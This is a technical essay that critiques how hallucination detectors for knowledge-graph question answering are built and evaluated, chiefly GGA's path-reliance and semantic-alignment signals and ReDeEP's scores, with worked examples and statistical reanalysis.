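Li and colleagues report a surprisingly high median PRD of 0.727. If every input token is either marked or unmarked, the two sets' shares of a head's attention add up to 1, as the follow-up paper states, and PRD equals twice the path's share minus 1. A PRD of 0.727 then means that the path receives (1 + 0.727) / 2, or about 86 percent, of all attention. Li and colleagues don't make this conversion.

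The path usually consists of 2 to 4 of the 20 triples. It would receive 10 to 20 percent of the attention if attention were spread evenly across the triples and nothing else received any. The prompt also contains instructions and the question, which presumably also receive some.

The first token receives far more attention. Language models direct a large part of their attention to it whatever it is, an effect known as an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that it received almost 80 percent of attention on a typical prompt in Llama 405B. They argue that this lets an attention head do almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in the much smaller Llama-2-7B, the model behind the median of 0.727, the first token often gets more than half of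 the attention in all but the two lowest layers.

A figure from *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough upper limit on PRD. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, 93 percent of heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. The first token, which normally lies outside the path, therefore received at least 28 percent of all attention. That leaves at most 72 percent for the path, so PRD could be at most 0.44. This estimate carries over only loosely, because Kiya and colleagues averaged over every position in 64-token passages of ordinary text, whereas Li and colleagues used the chat version of the model and measured only at the answer. Still, the gap between 0.44 and 0.727 is large.

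The most likely explanation is that the calculation covers only part of the prompt. Li and colleagues write that they normalise the attention scores to add up to 1, but they don't say over which tokens. If they included only the triples, 86 percent would be the path's share of the attention to the subgraph, which is more plausible. Another possibility is that the software marks the path's words wherever they occur. The film's name appears in many of the 20 triples, so this would mark many more tokens. The follow-up paper links to its code, which may show whether either explanation is right.

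Whether PRD is normalised over the triples alone affects what it can detect. Suppose a model ignores the subgraph and answers from memory, giving only 2 percent of its attention to the triples. If most of that 2 percent falls on the directed_by triple, a PRD normalised over the triples alone would be high. A reader could then conclude that the model relied heavily on a path it hardly used.

### Questions with several answers

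PRD adds up attention over the marked tokens, so it tends to rise when there are more of them. "Who directed Harbour Lights?" has one gold answer and one path triple, while "Who starred in Harbour Lights?" has five of each if the film has five credited actors. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 triples of equal length. The path's share is 5 percent for the first question and 25 percent for the second, so PRD rises from −0.90 to −0.50 although the head behaves the same way. Long names have a similar effect because they take up more tokens. Padding may also raise PRD, because when a question has fewer than 20 triples available, Li and colleagues repeat some to fill the prompt, which can put the path in it several times.

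Under the word-overlap rule, the number of answers may well be related to the hallucination label, in which case this does more than add noise. Suppose the correct answer is six actors, each with a two-word name. If the software compares the response with the whole gold list, a model that names only one of the six has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6. Its F1 is 0.29, just under the threshold of 0.3, so the response is labeled hallucinated although it contains nothing false. If the software instead compares the response with each gold name separately and keeps the best score, naming one actor passes, but the complete and correct list of six gets 0.29 and fails.

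Either way, questions with many answers would have both a higher PRD and more responses wrongly labelled as hallucinated. That could produce the pattern Li and colleagues expected even if the model took no shortcut. This too is an inference from their published method, and the size of the effect is unknown. Lists of six or more answers are probably uncommon, since the typical prompt has 2 to 4 path triples. The follow-up paper reports that controlled analyses rule out structural artefacts, but its main results don't hold the number of answers fixed.

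*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) faced the same problem when it measured the share of attention on a false claim in the prompt. The share was higher when models answered wrongly, but longer claims alone could have explained the difference. In a regression that controlled for each claim's token count, the share was still higher for wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The same regression could test PRD directly, with the number of path tokens and the number of gold answers as controls.

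## Measuring whether retrieved facts reach the model's hidden states

Attention weights show which tokens a head drew on, but not whether that information lasted to the end of the network and shaped the answer. GGA's other internal signal, semantic alignment, addresses this by comparing the answer's hidden states with the retrieved triples. The idea comes from research on retrieved text, where *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) built a detector from two scores. One measures how closely a response matches the parts of the passage that the model attended to, and the other measures how much the feed-forward layers change the model's predictions.

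### ReDeEP's two scores

Sun and colleagues study cases where the retrieved passage is accurate and relevant, but the response contradicts it or adds claims the passage doesn't support. They suspect that in these cases the model relies too little on the passage and too much on its parametric knowledge.

The External Context Score (ECS) covers the passage. For one attention head and one token of the response, the calculation has three steps:

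1. Rank the tokens of the passage by the attention weight the head gives them, and keep the top 10 percent.
2. Average the last-layer hidden states of those tokens. Call the result *e*.
3. Compare *e* with *x*, the last-layer hidden state of the response token.

The comparison uses cosine similarity:

ECS = (*e* · *x*) / (‖*e*‖ × ‖*x*‖)

Here *e* · *x* is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖*e*‖ and ‖*x*‖ are the vectors' lengths. The formula gives 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

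Suppose the passage has 20 tokens, so the top 10 percent is two tokens, and hidden states have two entries instead of the 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. If the two attended tokens have states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), then *e* is (0.9, 0.3). For a response token with state (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.78, the lengths are 0.95 and 1, and the ECS is 0.82. Averaging over all response tokens gives one ECS per head.

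The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) covers the feed-forward layers, where much of a model's stored knowledge is thought to reside. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that treats a hidden state from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Sun and colleagues apply it just before and just after a feed-forward layer. If *p* is the distribution before the layer and *q* the one after it, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between them:

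PKS = JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*) / *m*(*v*)] + ½ Σ *q*(*v*) ln[*q*(*v*) / *m*(*v*)]

The sums run over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *m*(*v*) is the average of *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*). The divergence is 0 if the layer changes nothing and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, if the two distributions have no tokens in common.

Suppose a model is asked who directed Harbour Lights, and the logit lens gives "Ana" 0.6 and "Tom" 0.4 before a layer, and 0.2 and 0.8 after it. The layer's PKS is 0.086. Because the divergence is symmetric, the reverse change, from "Tom" towards "Ana", would also score 0.086. PKS measures how much a layer changes the prediction, not whether the change came from stored knowledge or made the answer worse.

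### Combining the scores

ReDeEP adds up the PKS of selected layers and subtracts the ECS of selected heads. For each token *t*, the hallucination score is

*H*(*t*) = *α* × Σ PKS − *β* × Σ ECS

The first sum runs over the selected feed-forward layers and the second over the selected heads. The weights *α* and *β* are positive, so a high PKS raises the score and a high ECS lowers it. The score for a response is the average of its token scores. With one layer, one head, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the example values of 0.086 for PKS and 0.82 for ECS give a token score of 0.086 − 0.2 × 0.82 = −0.078. If the ECS were only 0.30, the score would rise to 0.026, suggesting that the token is more likely to be hallucinated.

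Sun and colleagues call this a regression, but they fix *α* at 1 and tune *β* and the number of heads and layers on labelled data. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of responses that people have checked for hallucinations, the token-level detector uses 1 head and 10 feed-forward layers for Llama-2-7B, but 3 heads and 30 of the 32 layers for Llama-3-8B. Using nearly every layer fits poorly with the paper's view that detection should focus on the later ones. The raw PKS values are tiny (the paper multiplies them by 100,000 or more to plot them), so the software presumably rescales the scores before adding them.

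The heads come from a ranking of "copying heads", which tend to raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. Sun and colleagues identify them from the model's weights alone. Heads that copy more strongly also tended to have a larger gap in ECS between truthful and hallucinated responses (correlation of 0.41).

A second version of ReDeEP works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the response, it finds the passage chunk that receives the most attention and compares the two using a separate embedding model, which turns text into a vector. This takes less compute and is usually more accurate. *InterpDetect* (2025), a later detector that reuses both scores, also uses chunks rather than tokens. But the chunk version of ECS no longer uses the model's hidden states, so it measures whether the response resembles the text the model attended to, not whether the fact reached the final layer.

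### Do the scores measure what causes hallucinations?

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average ECS on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. PKS was higher on hallucinated responses, especially in the later layers.

The 1,006 heads are closer to one observation than to 1,006 separate ones, because every head's ECS for a given response token uses the same hidden state *x*. The heads differ only in which passage tokens they select for *e*. If the hidden states of hallucinated responses are generally less similar to the passage, nearly all heads will show it.

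A low ECS can mean that the head attended to the wrong part of the passage, or that it attended to the right part but the information was lost later. Sun and colleagues tried to tell these apart by taking responses in which Llama-2-7B had hallucinated and finding the part of the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote the false statement. They then asked GPT-4o whether that part showed the conflict between passage and response, and it did in 77.5 percent of cases. This suggests that the model usually attends to the right place and loses the information afterwards, which is the main argument for looking at hidden states as well as attention. However, the experiment has no comparison figure for truthful responses or for randomly chosen parts of the passage, so it's hard to say how high 77.5 percent is.

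Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model directly, replacing the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, multiplying the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. As controls, they did the same to nearby heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers. They measured how much each intervention lowered the model's probability for responses known to be truthful. Both interventions had a larger effect when applied to the selected heads and layers than when applied to the controls.

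This is good evidence that the selected parts matter for producing truthful text, but weaker evidence about what causes hallucinations. The model generated no new responses in the test, so the test did not show a truthful answer turning into a hallucinated one. Noise in important heads may simply make the model worse at predicting any text. Measuring the effect on hallucinated responses too would have helped to check this, because an equal fall in their probability would have shown general damage. A tenfold increase in a layer's output is also far larger than anything in normal use.

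A further experiment comes closer to testing the causal claim because it changes what the model writes. When a token's hallucination score passes a threshold, a companion method called AARF strengthens the copying heads (by a factor of five on RAGTruth) and reduces the output of the selected feed-forward layers to a fifth. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the unmodified model's and more often judged the AARF answers more truthful. But AARF changes the heads and the layers together, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters, and the paper claims improvement only "to a certain extent".

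Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) raise a different objection in *LUMINA*. Even if the heads and layers do affect hallucination, Sun and colleagues never checked that ECS tracks use of the passage or that PKS tracks use of stored knowledge. Yeh and colleagues designed two replacement scores and tested whether they behaved as any valid measure should. For example, a measure of context use should be higher when the prompt contains the retrieved documents than when it has none. Their scores passed all four tests on four models. With more than 65,000 tokens per test, even a small difference would be statistically significant, but the tests do at least check whether the scores measure what they are meant to. The same check would be easy to run with triples, by comparing answers with and without the subgraph.

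### How well ReDeEP detects hallucinations

The table shows the AUC that Sun and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B on two datasets. RAGTruth contains question answering, news summaries and "data-to-text" writing, where the model describes a business from structured data. The version of Dolly used here contains summaries, question answering and information extraction, all with accurate context.

| Detector | What it uses | RAGTruth | Dolly |
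|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, chunks | attention, text similarity, feed-forward layers | 0.746 | 0.795 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | attention, hidden states, feed-forward layers | 0.733 | 0.688 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini checks each statement against the passage | 0.729 | 0.665 |
| ITI | classifier trained on the outputs of attention heads | 0.716 | 0.549 |
| SEP | classifier trained on hidden states to predict semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.607 |
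| SAPLMA | classifier trained on hidden states to predict truthfulness | 0.704 | 0.537 |
| TruLens | GPT-4o-mini rates the overlap with the passage | 0.651 | 0.711 |
| EigenScore | hidden states of several sampled answers | 0.605 | 0.679 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.509 | 0.683 |

On RAGTruth, the token version of ReDeEP leads RAGAS by less than 0.01, but it does not need to call a second model.

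The trained classifiers did much worse on Dolly, possibly because such classifiers learn features of a particular dataset instead of a general sign of hallucination. SAPLMA fell from 0.70 to 0.54, close to chance, and on Llama-3-8B it fell from 0.71 to 0.50. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the classifiers for Dolly, so a shortage of training examples could also explain the drop. ReDeEP's performance fell less, helped by the fact that Sun and colleagues chose its heads, layers and weights separately for each dataset. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report that ReDeEP's AUC on Dolly was 0.50 for Llama-3-8B when its settings were tuned on RAGTruth.

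The same paper casts doubt on the RAGTruth result itself. Dubanowska and colleagues reran the token version on Llama-2-7B and scored each task separately:

| Task | Share of responses hallucinated | ReDeEP's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 86% | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 |
| Summaries | 46% | 0.577 |
| All three together | – | 0.732 |

The AUC for all tasks combined is higher than for any single task. This can happen because the combined AUC also counts pairs of responses from different tasks. Data-to-text responses are usually hallucinated, so a detector that gives them all a high score will rank most of these pairs correctly, even if it can't distinguish hallucinated from truthful responses within the task. Dubanowska and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that labels every data-to-text response hallucinated and every other response truthful, which reached an AUC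 of 0.712.

The mix of tasks may also explain part of the earlier result on 1,006 heads, because Sun and colleagues pooled the tasks there too. Their hallucinated group has disproportionately many data-to-text responses, and hidden states may match structured data less closely than prose whether or not the response is true. The question answering score of 0.636 is probably the most relevant to knowledge graph question answering. It is better than chance, but a simple logistic regression on the model's hidden states scored 0.690.

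Later methods keep the idea of two scores but compute them differently. Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, uses semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A small classifier estimates it from a single hidden state, without sampling. The context score measures how far the estimate for a response token is from the estimates for the passage tokens it attends to. The knowledge score is the change in the estimate across a feed-forward layer. Replacing ReDeEP's scores with these changed the AUC on RAGTruth from 0.783 to 0.782 for Llama 3, from 0.699 to 0.703 for Mistral and from 0.761 to 0.784 for Qwen2.5. These differences are too small to mean much. Elsewhere, Wang reports an AUC of only 0.727 for ReDeEP's two scores together on Llama 3 and doesn't explain why it differs from 0.783.

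Yeh and colleagues report larger gains on another dataset, HalluRAG, where their detector scored 0.915 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.677 for ReDeEP. But length-normalised entropy, a much simpler measure based on token probabilities, scored 0.910. On RAGTruth, their detector scored 0.04 higher than ReDeEP on Llama-2-7B, but ReDeEP scored slightly higher on Llama-3-8B.

### From passages to triples

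Zhu and colleagues later tested ReDeEP itself on answers from knowledge graphs. Li and colleagues instead designed a new measure for triples, the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS). They cite ReDeEP's finding that a model can attend to the right text without carrying it into its final hidden states, and they expect hallucinated answers to have a low SAS. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Choose triples.** Start with the triples on the shortest path from the question's entity to the gold answer, and add neighbouring triples that share an entity with that path. Like path reliance, SAS therefore depends on the gold answer.
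2. **Encode each triple.** Write it as a string such as "Harbour Lights directed_by Ana Ruiz", pass it through the same language model, and average the hidden states of its tokens. This gives one vector *g* per triple.
3. **Match each answer token.** Take the token's hidden state *h* from one of the top layers, compute its cosine similarity with every *g*, and keep the highest value.
4. **Average** these values over the answer tokens.

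For an answer with *n* tokens, the formula is

SAS = (1 / *n*) × Σ max [(*h* · *g*) / (‖*h*‖ × ‖*g*‖)]

The maximum is over the chosen triples, and the sum is over the answer tokens. In theory SAS can range from −1 to 1, but Li and colleagues restrict it to between 0 and 1.

Unlike ECS, SAS doesn't use attention. It also seems to encode each triple on its own, outside the prompt, whereas ECS uses the hidden states that the model computed for the passage tokens while answering. SAS therefore compares the answer with a general representation of the triple's text, so it can't directly show that the model took the answer from the triple in its prompt. If the model learned the answer "Ana Ruiz" in training, the hidden states for that name may match the directed_by triple about as well as if the name had come from the prompt.

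GGA also has no counterpart to PKS. Li and colleagues describe a low SAS as a sign that the feed-forward layers have drifted towards parametric knowledge. But the hidden states they use contain the output of both attention and feed-forward layers, so a low score can't show which is responsible.

### A worked example

The table shows SAS for three possible answers to "Who directed Harbour Lights?" Ana Ruiz is correct, Tom Vale is the actor, and Nina Holt does not appear in the subgraph. The similarities are invented but close to the values in the paper, where the median SAS is 0.374. Each word counts as one token.

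| Answer token | directed_by triple (Ana Ruiz) | starred_actor triple (Tom Vale) | release_year triple (2001) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Ruiz | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Tom | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Vale | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Nina | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Holt | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Averaging the last column for each answer gives an SAS of 0.45 for "Ana Ruiz", 0.46 for "Tom Vale" and 0.29 for "Nina Holt". The score separates the invented name from the other two, but it can't tell the director from the actor because both of their names appear in triples.

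The result also depends on whether the chosen triples include those on the path to the gold answer, which the paper leaves unclear. The definition of SAS suggests that they do, but the appendix excludes path triples from the set of neighbouring triples. If the software followed the appendix, the example would lose its directed_by triple. The best matches for "Ana" and "Ruiz" would be 0.31 and 0.27, and the correct answer would score 0.29, almost the same as "Nina Holt" (0.28) and well below "Tom Vale" (0.46). Li and colleagues found a higher average SAS among truthful answers, which suggests that the software keeps the path triples.

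Token position affects this score, as it does path reliance. A model uses a token's top-layer hidden state mainly to predict the next token. The state at "Tom" may therefore carry more information about "Vale" than about "Tom", and the state at "Vale" more about whatever follows the answer. For answers of one or two tokens, much of the score could reflect the end of the answer instead of the name. The effect may depend on which layer the software uses, and the paper specifies only that it is near the top.

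### Why similarity is not entailment

SAS measures whether the answer's hidden states resemble the triple's, not whether the triple entails the answer. A triple entails an answer if the answer must be true whenever the triple is. For example, the triple (Harbour Lights, starred_actor, Tom Vale) entails that Tom Vale acted in the film, but not that he directed it.

The same answer can have nearly the same SAS whether it is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't compare the relation in the question with the relation in the triple. If the question is changed to "Who starred in Harbour Lights?", "Tom Vale" becomes correct, but its best match is still the same starred_actor triple. The score may shift a little because the question affects the answer's hidden states.

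The direction of a relation causes a similar problem. The triples (Harbour Lights, sequel_of, Night Ferry) and (Night Ferry, sequel_of, Harbour Lights) contradict each other but contain the same words. Word order affects the hidden states, but averaging them into one vector probably removes much of the difference between the two triples.

Experiments on text show that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on how the hallucinations were produced. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how closely responses resembled their source documents, using separate embedding models and related measures rather than the answering model's hidden states. Sinha set the detector's threshold to catch about 95 percent of hallucinated responses. When the hallucinations were answers swapped in from other questions, the detector wrongly flagged no faithful responses. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote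 false but plausible answers, it flagged every faithful response.

A moderately good detector could fail a test that requires catching 95 percent of hallucinations, but this one also failed an easier test. When Sinha lowered the target to 80 percent, it still flagged 90 percent of the faithful responses, which is worse than flagging responses at random. A larger embedding model from OpenAI did no better at the 95 percent target. The hallucinations were detectable in principle, since GPT-4o-mini, when asked to judge the responses, wrongly flagged only 7 percent of the faithful ones, although it caught just 67 percent of the hallucinations.

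"Nina Holt" is like a swapped answer, and "Tom Vale" is like a plausible one. If the comparison holds for triples, SAS should work best when the model names something outside the subgraph and worst when it picks the wrong entity from inside it. The second kind of error can be very common. Sawczyn and colleagues' main pipeline returns only entities from the subgraph, so all its wrong answers are of that kind.

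Replacing similarity with an automatic entailment check may not be enough. Sinha also tested models trained to judge whether one text entails another. At roughly the same catch rate, one model wrongly flagged every faithful response, and a stronger combination of two wrongly flagged 57 percent.

Some questions also need more than one triple, which SAS can't represent because it keeps only the best match for each token. In the PLS Inc. case from Zhu and colleagues, the triple that links the company to Dealmakers Expo as its sponsor is true and relevant, and it should give a high similarity because it contains the name of the wrong answer. The answer lacks a second triple giving its type as "Business conference", but that absence can't lower the maximum similarity set by the first triple.

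## What the statistical tests of path reliance and semantic alignment show

The definitions of path reliance (PRD) and semantic alignment (SAS) both have flaws, but the signals can still be useful if they separate hallucinated answers from truthful ones. To test this, Li and colleagues compared the two signals across 5,000 answers, then trained the GGA detector on a larger set. Both signals differ between hallucinated and truthful answers by more than chance would explain, but the differences are modest. A detector that uses only these two signals is weak. GGA achieves most of its accuracy only when it also uses features such as the answer's length and the number of commas.

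### The experiment

All the questions come from the one-step part of MetaQA, which has 96,106 training questions, 9,992 development questions and 9,947 test questions. In each question, a single link in the graph leads from the topic to an answer. Every prompt contains 20 triples, always including those that lead to the gold answer.

Llama-2-7B answered 5,000 of the development questions for the statistical analysis. For the detector, Li and colleagues sampled 37,500 training questions, using 30,000 to fit it and 7,500 to validate it. They then tested it on the full test set. They repeated the detector experiment with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a newer open model.

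### How far apart the averages are

A t-test checks whether two group averages differ by more than random variation would explain. The statistic *t* is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary from sample to sample. Cohen's *d* is the same difference divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so it measures how far apart the groups are regardless of the number of answers.

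| Signal | *t* | *p*-value | *d* | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRD | −3.31 | 0.00095 | −0.18 | −0.047 |
| SAS | 10.96 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The signs show that truthful answers have a slightly lower PRD and a higher SAS on average than hallucinated ones, as Li and colleagues expected. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual benchmarks for *d* as 0.2 (small), 0.5 (medium) and 0.8 (large), but warns that they are arbitrary. The correlations look weaker than the *d*-values partly because hallucinated answers are rare. Squaring the correlations shows that PRD accounts for about 0.2 percent of the variation in the labels and SAS for about 2.3 percent.

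PRD's small difference may be mostly a side effect of its correlation with SAS, which is −0.26. Answers with a low SAS tend to have a high PRD and are also more often hallucinated, so PRD would correlate with the label even if it had no connection of its own to hallucination. Multiplying −0.26 by SAS's correlation with the label, 0.15, gives an expected correlation of about −0.04, and the observed one is −0.047. After adjusting for SAS, PRD's remaining correlation with the label is below 0.01 in size. In a sample of 5,000, a correlation must be about 0.028 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

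Li and colleagues don't make this adjustment. They treat the weak correlation between the signals as a sign that the two complement each other. They could still be right, because the adjustment covers only linear relationships, and PRD might matter in a nonlinear way.

### Why a tiny p-value does not make a good detector

The *p*-value for SAS is extremely small. That is overwhelming evidence that the two averages differ, but it says little about how well SAS can sort individual answers. The formula that links *t* to *d*, which Lakens gives in a rearranged form, shows why:

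*t* = *d* / √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of truthful and hallucinated answers. For a given *d*, *t* grows with the square root of the sample size. If Li and colleagues had analysed 500 answers with the same *d* and share of hallucinations, the *t* for PRD would have been −1.05, which is not significant. With 50,000 answers it would have been −10.5, although the two groups would overlap just as much.

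Genetics has the same problem. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) discusses gene variants that have a statistically significant link to a disease but do little to predict who will get it. Significance and predictive power depend on different properties of the data, and a strong predictor may not look highly significant.

For detection, the AUC is more informative, and *d* gives a good estimate of it. Suppose SAS follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group, with the same standard deviation *σ*. The two averages are then *d* × *σ* apart. Now pick one truthful and one hallucinated answer at random and subtract the second score from the first. The result is *d* × *σ* on average, and its standard deviation is √2 × *σ* because both scores vary. The probability that the truthful answer has the higher SAS is therefore

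AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For PRD, the size of *d* gives the probability that the hallucinated answer has the higher score.

Austin and Steyerberg derived this formula in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (2012) and tested it in simulations. It was very accurate for normally distributed data as long as the predicted AUC stayed below 0.8 to 0.9, and least accurate for one heavily skewed distribution. They also applied it to 9,298 heart attack patients, using age to predict death within 30 days. The formula gave an AUC of 0.760, and the actual value was 0.759.

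Li and colleagues don't convert their effect sizes, but they trained detectors on each signal alone, so we can compare the formula's predictions with the detectors' results.

| Signal | AUC predicted from *d* | Actual AUC, Llama-2 | Actual AUC, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| SAS | 0.664 | 0.632 | 0.633 |

The effect sizes come from Llama-2, so it is fairer to compare them with the Llama-2 column. The two match closely, even though the detectors were tested on different questions. On Qwen2.5, PRD is barely better than chance.

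Suppose 72 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. At an AUC of about 0.66, a SAS threshold that catches half of them (36) would also flag 27 percent of the truthful answers, or about 255 false alarms. A PRD threshold that catches half would produce about 400 false alarms.

### Combining the two signals

Li and colleagues also split the 5,000 answers into four groups at the median of each signal (0.727 for PRD and 0.374 for SAS).

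| PRD | SAS | Share hallucinated | Average PRD | Average SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | 5.0% | 0.701 | 0.452 |
| high | high | 9.5% | 0.752 | 0.421 |
| high | low | 10.9% | 0.754 | 0.344 |
| low | low | 22.2% | 0.707 | 0.340 |

If a model hallucinates because it fixates on the short path from question to answer, answers with a high PRD should be hallucinated more often than answers with a low PRD. This is true when SAS is high (9.5 against 5.0 percent), but when SAS is low, the answers with a low PRD are hallucinated about twice as often (22.2 against 10.9 percent). Each group has roughly 1,000 or more answers, so neither difference is probably due to chance.

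Li and colleagues call this result counterintuitive. They suggest that a model may rely on "scattered and weakly grounded signals" when it spreads its attention over the whole subgraph without absorbing the facts. But the groups with a low PRD didn't spread their attention widely. Under the conversion described earlier, an average PRD of 0.707 means that 85 percent of the attention went to the path. In the group with a high PRD and a low SAS, the figure was 88 percent.

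There is a simpler explanation for the 22.2 percent. The marked path leads to the gold answer, so a lower PRD means the model attends less to the triple that contains the answer. A low SAS means the answer is not very similar to the nearby triples. A model that overlooks the directed_by triple and invents "Nina Holt" would probably have low values of both. This doesn't explain why a high PRD goes with more hallucinations when SAS is high. The number of gold answers might explain that, since questions with many answers can raise PRD and also cause the overlap rule to reject true but incomplete answers.

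### The share of hallucinated answers

The paper doesn't state what share of the 5,000 answers was hallucinated, but its statistics imply two slightly different values. For SAS, *d* / *t* is 0.60 / 10.96. Squaring this gives 0.0030, which must equal 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂. With 5,000 answers in total, about 360 were hallucinated, or 7.2 percent. The PRD figures give 7.3 percent.

The four groups imply a higher share. Because both splits are at the median, the group with two high values must be as large as the group with two low values. The two mixed groups must also be the same size as each other. If the high-high and low-low groups each contain a share *a* of all answers, each mixed group contains 0.5 − *a*, and the overall percentage of hallucinated answers is

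(9.5 + 22.2) × *a* + (5.0 + 10.9) × (0.5 − *a*) = 7.95 + 15.8 × *a*

Even if *a* were 0, the share would be 7.95 percent. For two normally distributed signals with a correlation of −0.26, *a* is about 0.21, and the share is 11.2 percent. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the SAS figures are consistent with a share of at most 7.3 percent.

One possible cause is that the two analyses used different labels. The paper is inconsistent about its labelling rule, and exact match would mark more answers as hallucinated than word overlap. The choice also changes the effect sizes implied by the same *t*-values. If 11.2 percent of answers were hallucinated, *d* would be only 0.15 for PRD and 0.49 for SAS, with expected AUCs of 0.54 and 0.64.

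The hallucination rates in the groups also fit poorly with the t-test for PRD, in which hallucinated answers have a higher average PRD. If *a* is 0.21, then 12.2 percent of the answers in the low-PRD half are hallucinated, compared with 10.3 percent in the high-PRD half. Both results can be true if a minority of hallucinated answers have a very high PRD, but then a high PRD is not a general warning sign.

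### The detector and its ablation

GGA feeds its features to XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can learn conditional rules, such as treating a low PRD as risky only when SAS is also low, which suits the pattern in the four groups. Because hallucinated answers are rare, Li and colleagues gave them extra weight in training.

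Besides PRD and SAS, the detector uses features of the output text:

- its length
- how repetitive it is
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are unique
- whether it has the "ans:" prefix
- the number of commas and question marks.

An ablation study removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. Li and colleagues compared four sets of features:

| Features | AUC, Llama-2 | Recall, Llama-2 | AUC, Qwen2.5 | Recall, Qwen2.5 |
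|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.550 | 0.476 | 0.507 | 0.677 |
| SAS | 0.632 | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.653 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.673 | 0.517 |
| PRD, SAS and surface features | 0.833 | 0.522 | 0.851 | 0.530 |

Adding PRD to SAS raises the AUC by 0.025 on Llama-2 and by 0.040 on Qwen2.5. PRD alone is almost useless on Qwen2.5, so the gain there suggests that it carries some information, but only in combination with SAS. This is the paper's best evidence for measuring both.

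The ablation doesn't include precision, so its recall columns are hard to interpret. For example, PRD alone catches 67.7 percent of the hallucinated answers on Qwen2.5, but with an AUC of 0.507 it can do that only by also flagging roughly two-thirds of the truthful answers.

The surface features bring by far the largest gain, about 0.18 on both models. But Li and colleagues describe the combination of PRD and SAS as the foundation of the detector, with the surface features "helping to refine and enhance prediction precision". They also label the full detector "GGA (PRD + SAS)" in their main results table, so a reader could easily credit the two internal signals with an AUC of 0.83.

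### The missing surface-only detector

The ablation has no row for the surface features alone, so it is impossible to tell how much PRD and SAS add to what can be learned from the answer's text. Training the same XGBoost detector on only the surface features would settle this. The internal signals would be redundant in GGA if that detector scored about 0.83 on Llama-2, but would be contributing a great deal if it scored 0.70.

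We can roughly estimate the AUC of the surface features alone by assuming that they are independent of the internal signals and that the formula Φ(*d* / √2) applies to each combined score, so that the squares of the *d*-values add up. On Llama-2, the full detector's AUC of 0.833 corresponds to a *d* of 1.37, and the 0.657 for PRD and SAS corresponds to 0.57. That leaves a *d* of 1.24 for the surface features, or an AUC of 0.81. The same calculation for Qwen2.5 gives 0.83. PRD and SAS would then add only about 0.02 to the AUC of a detector that uses only the answer. The true surface-only AUC would be higher if the two sets of features overlap, and lower if they work mainly in combination.

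There are good reasons to expect a high score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length alone rivalled several more complex detectors. In GGA, some surface features, including length and the number of commas, are also closely related to the labelling rule. Commas roughly count the items in a list, and a list much longer than the gold set has a low overlap with it. If the "ans:" prefix is missing, the software may extract the wrong text as the answer. GGA could therefore partly be learning which output formats fail the labelling rule.

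Other studies have made this kind of comparison, with varying results. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which covers models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used response length alone had an AUC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the query type and one other feature raised it to only 0.858.

An internal detector can also pass a test that controls for output length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four groups by length. A detector based on the model's internal states had an AUC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so differences in length can't account for its success. The AUC was lower, at 0.865, for the longest tenth of outputs, but there were only 31 of them.

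*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks, with a text-only score as a control. As used there, the HaluEval benchmark puts prepared correct and hallucinated answers in the prompt. On this benchmark, a simple measure of text similarity reached an AUC of 0.98, and the paper's own detector, which reads hidden states, reached 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers, that detector's AUC fell to 0.62.

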